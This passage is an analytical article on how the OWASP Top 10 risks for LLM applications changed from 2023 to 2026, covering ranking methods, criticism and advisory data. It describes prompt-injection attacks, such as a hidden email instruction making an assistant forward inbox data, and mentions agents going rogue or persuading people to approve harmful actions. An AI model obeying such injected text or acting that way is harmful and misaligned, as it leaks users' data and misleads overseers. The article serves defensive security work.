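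Dunn said that this entry had gone into Supply Chain. That explanation is incomplete, because in 2023 OWASP had explicitly limited the entry to plugins that developers write themselves and left other companies' plugins to the supply chain entry. Much of the advice for plugin developers now appears in other entries. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* now recommends cleaning the model's inputs and outputs and testing the code with automated tools, in wording very close to that of the old plugin entry. The database problem now appears under Improper Output Handling, which has added a recommendation to use queries that keep the model's text separate from the command.

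The two 2025 entries include the general principle of validating input, but they omit a more specific instruction from 2023. OWASP had told plugin developers to accept separate parameters instead of one free text field, and to check the type and range of each. Under that instruction, the weather plugin would accept a city name but not a web address that an attacker could replace with their own.

OWASP gave no reason for the removal. The old entry's vocabulary had probably become dated, since four of its nine references were to OpenAI's documentation and sample code for ChatGPT plugins. The 2025 text uses "extensions" and notes that vendors also call them tools, skills or plugins.

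### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

Excessive Agency is the weakness that lets an LLM system do damage when its model produces an unexpected or manipulated output. OWASP traces it to three causes and illustrates them with an assistant that summarizes a user's email. The developer chose an extension that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker emails the user a hidden instruction that makes the model search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker.

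The first cause, excessive functionality, is that the extension can do more than the task requires. An extension that only reads mail could not have forwarded anything. The second, excessive permissions, is that other systems allow the extension to do more than it needs to. If the assistant logs in to the mail service with read-only access, the service refuses to send the message even though the extension has a function for sending. The third, excessive autonomy, is that the extension can act without a person's approval. If the user has to review each message and press "send", they might notice the strange recipient.

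Any one of these measures can stop the forwarding, even if the model does not detect the attack. But they have to cover every way data can leave the system. If the assistant can also open web pages, the attacker can make it request a web address containing the stolen text, and read-only access to the mailbox does not prevent that. This is why OWASP also tells developers to remove any extension the system does not need.

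All three causes were already in the 2023 entry, as was the mailbox example, although there the attacker only sent spam. OWASP said it had expanded the entry because agents were becoming more common and acting with less direct human oversight. The additions are modest. OWASP now explains that agents call a model repeatedly and feed earlier outputs into later calls, and it warns that a prompt injection can come from a compromised extension or another agent.

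The 2025 edition also relaxed the 2023 advice that a person should approve all actions before the system takes them, limiting it to "high-impact" actions. This is realistic, because an agent that asks permission for every step is of little use. But developers have to decide for themselves what counts as high-impact, and a series of small actions can do a lot of harm.

### A separate list for agents

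Two of the 34 candidates in June 2024 were about autonomous agents, and neither became an entry. OWASP instead gave the subject its own list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, announced on 10 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Wilson said that agents had moved from experiments to real deployments that year and brought "a different class of threats". In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the new list's leaders wrote that the project had already discussed excessive agency but needed to go deeper (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

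Some of the ten agentic entries each cover part of the 2025 entry on Excessive Agency. Tool Misuse is close to excessive functionality, and Identity and Privilege Abuse is close to excessive permissions. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation concerns a weakness in human approval, the remedy for excessive autonomy, since an agent's confident, polished explanation can persuade a person to approve a harmful action. Other agentic entries cover attacks that the 2025 entry barely touches, in which an attacker poisons an agent's memory and changes its behaviour long afterwards, forges messages between agents, or starts an error that spreads through a chain of automated systems.

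Sotiropoulos and colleagues say these risks are not theoretical, and name an incident for six of the ten. The incidents include EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made an AI assistant leak data, and a "meltdown" at the coding platform Replit, their example of an agent going rogue. They name no incident for identity abuse, forged messages, cascading failures or misplaced human trust, so, at least in their announcement, the case for those four relies more on expert judgment.

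OWASP kept Excessive Agency in the 2026 edition of the LLM list, alongside the new, separate agentic list. That edition also shows how its risks correspond to those on the agentic list. Wilson promised that the LLM list would remain a core resource with regular updates.

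## The new ranking, its critics and later incident data

OWASP lists its risks in order of criticality, so a change of rank matters even where the text hardly changed. In the 2025 edition, Sensitive Information Disclosure rose from sixth to second and Supply Chain from fifth to third. Wilson explained both moves to Infosecurity Magazine when the list came out. He said developers often assumed that a model would protect private data by itself, but there had been "repeated incidents" of exposure through model outputs or compromised systems. Supply chain risks had been mostly theoretical in 2023, but by late 2024 he was calling the AI supply chain "a dumpster fire of epic proportions", with poisoned models and tainted datasets doing real damage. The article does not name any of the incidents, models or datasets involved.

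Improper Output Handling fell from second to fifth as Sensitive Information Disclosure, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning passed it. Wilson gave the magazine no reason for the fall, and OWASP does not seem to have published one. The same is true of the largest move, the old denial-of-service entry's fall from fourth to tenth. The team had just widened that entry to cover uncontrolled costs and copied models, which should have raised its rank, if anything. Excessive Agency rose from eighth to sixth because Insecure Plugin Design, which had been above it, was removed from the list and denial of service dropped below it.

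### Harang's objections

Rich Harang, who works in LLM security and had contributed to the previous version, published his criticism on 8 January 2025 in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*. He first posted it as a Bluesky thread after a first reading, and he presents it as one person's opinion. He was glad that the list existed and thought OWASP had got Prompt Injection, the most important entry, basically right. He also called the advice on output handling, an entry that had just dropped three places, "both correct and critically important". He liked the remedies under Excessive Agency but would have called it "Failure to Implement Least Privilege", after the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. He didn't object to the text on Misinformation but didn't think it belonged on a list of security risks.

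Harang's main complaint is that titles, threats and remedies often don't match. For example, Sensitive Information Disclosure recommends homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. This protects a customer's prompts from a dishonest server operator, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from telling a user a colleague's salary, because the user has to be able to read the reply. Harang also noticed that this entry advises developers to conceal the system prompt, while System Prompt Leakage advises them not to rely on its secrecy.

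Harang considered the gap in Data and Model Poisoning more serious. OWASP recommends tracking versions of the training data but not restricting who can change it, which he thought was the most important protection. Cleaning a poisoned dataset is wasted work if the attacker can still write to it. He also found the entry hard to tell apart from Supply Chain. Under Unbounded Consumption, he objected that much of the advice deals with attacks that unlimited queries make possible, such as model extraction, rather than with the unlimited queries themselves. He pointed out that watermarking a model's output doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

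He was milder about the two new entries. He called System Prompt Leakage a decent discussion under a confusing name, since "the risk isn't the prompt leaking, it's thinking it won't". OWASP's fourth piece of advice there was to enforce all security controls outside the model, and he wanted it listed first. He thought Vector and Embedding Weaknesses could be split among Prompt Injection, Excessive Agency and Supply Chain, but still recommended the entry to readers who think of it as "RAG Security".

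The complaints about overlap carry limited weight, because Wilson never aimed for separate categories. A mismatch between threat and remedy does more harm. Paying for homomorphic encryption, for example, won't stop a company's chatbot from revealing salaries. OWASP later moved closer to Harang's view of where to put the controls. The 2026 edition opens by telling readers to stop trying to build a model that can't be fooled, and to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. Its leaders may have reached this view without him.

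### What 100 security advisories contain

Harang compared the list with his own experience. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) compared it with public records, which the OWASP team had struggled to do in 2024. The researchers searched GitHub Security Advisories, which are notices about flaws in open-source packages, from January 2025 to January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "openai" and "langchain". They found 295 advisories on 133 packages. After reading about every package, they excluded 33 whose main purpose was unrelated to LLMs, then drew 100 advisories at random from the remaining 260.

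Two researchers independently assigned each of the 100 to one or more of the 2025 categories, then discussed their differences. Their agreement before the discussion was good, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. This measure accounts for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1.

| 2025 rank | Category | Advisories out of 100 | Most often together with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt Injection | 18 | Output Handling, Excessive Agency (10 each) |
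| 2 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 | Supply Chain (8) |
| 3 | Supply Chain | 44 | Excessive Agency (12) |
| 4 | Data and Model Poisoning | 7 | Supply Chain, Unbounded Consumption (2 each) |
| 5 | Improper Output Handling | 12 | Prompt Injection (10) |
| 6 | Excessive Agency | 20 | Supply Chain (12) |
| 7 | System Prompt Leakage | 0 | – |
| 8 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 | None |
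| 9 | Misinformation | 0 | – |
| 10 | Unbounded Consumption | 17 | Sensitive Information Disclosure, Poisoning (2 each) |

The counts add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories had several labels. Seven combined Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency. In one of these, the attacker's text influences the values the model passes to a tool, the application doesn't check them, and the tool runs them as a command. Of the 18 advisories labelled Prompt Injection, 13 also had at least one of the other two labels. Most advisories labelled Unbounded Consumption had no other label.

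The table gives some support to Supply Chain's high rank and suggests that Unbounded Consumption did not belong in last place, but it doesn't show how the categories ranked between those two should be ordered. With a sample of 100 from 260, a share of 20% has a margin of error of about plus or minus six percentage points, so the differences between 20%, 18% and 17% could easily be due to sampling.

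Even the count of 44 for Supply Chain needs careful interpretation, because each advisory concerns a package that other developers build into their own software, so almost any flaw in it is a supply chain risk for them. The most common flaws under this label were ordinary ones, such as letting an attacker run operating-system commands (nine cases) or leaving an important function without a login (six). Wilson had cited poisoned models and datasets to justify the entry's rise, but only seven advisories were about poisoning. Four of those involved unsafe loading of stored data, the weakness that malicious pickling exploits.

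The zeros also don't mean that a risk is rare. Yang and colleagues extracted the system prompts of 89% of the applications they tested, yet none of these advisories is about a leaked prompt. Misinformation is even less likely to appear, because an advisory names a package, the affected versions and, if possible, a fix. When a chatbot misinforms a traveller about refunds, there may be no faulty version to name or patch. Shifat and colleagues warn that the zeros may reflect what people report. Their source also leaves out undisclosed flaws and flaws in companies' private applications, and it doesn't measure damage.

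The researchers found no new kind of coding flaw specific to LLMs. Most of the advisories matched established types in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weaknesses. But advisories have no field for whether a model was involved, so the labelling had to be done by hand. An advisory may correctly record a command injection but omit that the attacker did it through a chatbot.

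### Votes and incidents in the 2026 edition

Wilson and Lambros led the 2026 edition, Constantin (2026) reports in *The hardest AI security problems ...*, and this time OWASP gave data a formal role. According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, the team gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. It then used classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to identify the 6,639 records (86%) with enough detail to use. The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of the ranking and the incidents one quarter. Wilson said it was the first time in three years that the team had enough data to influence the result.

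The project's leaders kept most of the weight on the vote because they didn't want one noisy year of incident data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. Voters can also identify a danger before it causes incidents. When the team surveyed experts in early 2024, Wilson was looking for risks that "may not be showing up in our data", according to Malware News.

| Entry, by its 2026 name | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
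|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

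Between 2025 and 2026, Excessive Agency, Unbounded Consumption and Misinformation moved up the ranking and Improper Output Handling moved down. The other six entries stayed in the same order relative to one another. Unbounded Consumption rose four places and Excessive Agency three, although Invicti calls Excessive Agency the biggest climb.

Votes and incident data agreed closely on Excessive Agency, and OWASP's explanation is that the damage now happens with agents. In a Japanese column on the new edition, NTT Data Intellilink (2026) notes that OWASP added little to the entry's text, and concludes that a danger OWASP had already described was now occurring in practice. Larry Maccherone, founder of the company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that he doubted the ranking because an AI system needs considerable agency to find and repair its own security gaps. This is a fair warning against removing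 permissions indiscriminately, but OWASP objects to permissions beyond what the task requires, and an agent can repair code without access to anyone's mailbox.

Unbounded Consumption rose mainly because of the vote, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* by the security company Mend.io. One request to an agent can now trigger dozens or hundreds of paid operations, and the new text recommends spending caps, which were missing from the 2025 edition.

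Misinformation rose because it ranked near the top in the incident data, although voters put it near the bottom. This was the widest gap on the list. Incident counts don't measure cost, so they don't establish Mend.io's conclusion that "the most expensive failures are the ones with no attacker". A different mix of databases could also have produced a different rank. Shifat and colleagues found no misinformation in records of software flaws, while OWASP's collection included a database of AI harms, where false answers are much more likely to appear.

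The fall of Improper Output Handling is harder to justify. OWASP widened the entry to cover, for instance, programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output, letting an attacker extract data. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP tool called DockSec, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because everything above it had become more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". His explanation may hold for Excessive Agency, but it is less convincing for Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which had one advisory in the GitHub sample compared with twelve for output handling.

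### Why prompt injection stayed first

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which experienced teams spend money on keeping attackers out. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

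OWASP probably combined scores instead of ranks, because a weighted average of ranks would probably not have kept prompt injection first. It ranked first in the vote and at best eleventh in the incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. An entry that came second in both would average 2 and beat it, and Invicti reports that the vote and data fully agreed on Sensitive Information Disclosure, the entry in second place. With scores, a large enough lead in the vote can make up for a very poor result in the data. For example, using invented figures, if prompt injection scored 100 in the vote and 5 in the incidents, its total would be 76.25, while a rival with 70 and 85 would get 73.75.

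The defence effect is plausible, but one could say the same of any risk with few incidents, and there are at least two other explanations. Wilson offered one in 2024, when he said that prompt injection is a matter of degree and fits badly into records of distinct flaws. The other is that incidents end up under a different heading. Eric (2026), writing on the Taiwanese site iThome, describes a diagram in the 2026 document that separates the ways into a system, the weaknesses that amplify an attack, and the resulting harm. If someone uses a hidden instruction to make an agent delete files, a classifier that picks only one category may well choose Excessive Agency. In the GitHub sample, where advisories could have several labels, prompt injection appeared in 18 of 100, more than most other categories.

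The idea that defences are working is also hard to reconcile with Wilson's own statement to ReversingLabs that attackers were improving their techniques faster than models were learning to detect them. Both can be true if the software around the model provides the protection, but OWASP would then need evidence about that software.

Researchers could test OWASP's explanation by sending the same set of injections to a random sample of live applications, with permission, and recording each one's defences. If the explanation is right, attacks should rarely succeed against well-defended applications and often succeed against the rest. Companies could also publish how many injection attempts they block. Many blocked attempts and few successes would support OWASP's explanation, while few attempts would suggest that attackers prefer other methods. OWASP could also relabel its existing 6,639 incidents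 with every category that applies. If prompt injection then rose sharply in the ranking, the low count would be largely due to how the incidents were sorted.

### Why the 2026 order does not grade the 2025 one

Excessive Agency rose three places in the 2026 ranking and Improper Output Handling fell five. These moves don't necessarily correct mistakes made in 2024, because OWASP changed its method between the editions and redrew several entries. Hidden Context Exposure covers more than leaked system prompts, and Data and Model Poisoning now includes tampering during further training of an existing model.

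People were also using LLMs differently. Jeremy London, of Keeper Security, told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, but that by 2026 agents with memory, tools and permissions were normal. Excessive Agency may therefore have belonged in sixth place in 2024 and in third by 2026.

Agreement between the two editions proves little either. Six entries kept their relative order, but three quarters of the 2026 ranking came from another vote by practitioners, many of whom had presumably read the 2025 list. A fairer test would take only incidents from before the final vote in October 2024, classify them by the 2025 definitions and compare the result with the 2025 order. Even that test would measure only how often each risk led to incidents. OWASP ranks risks by how critical they are, and a rare incident can be more serious than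 many common ones.
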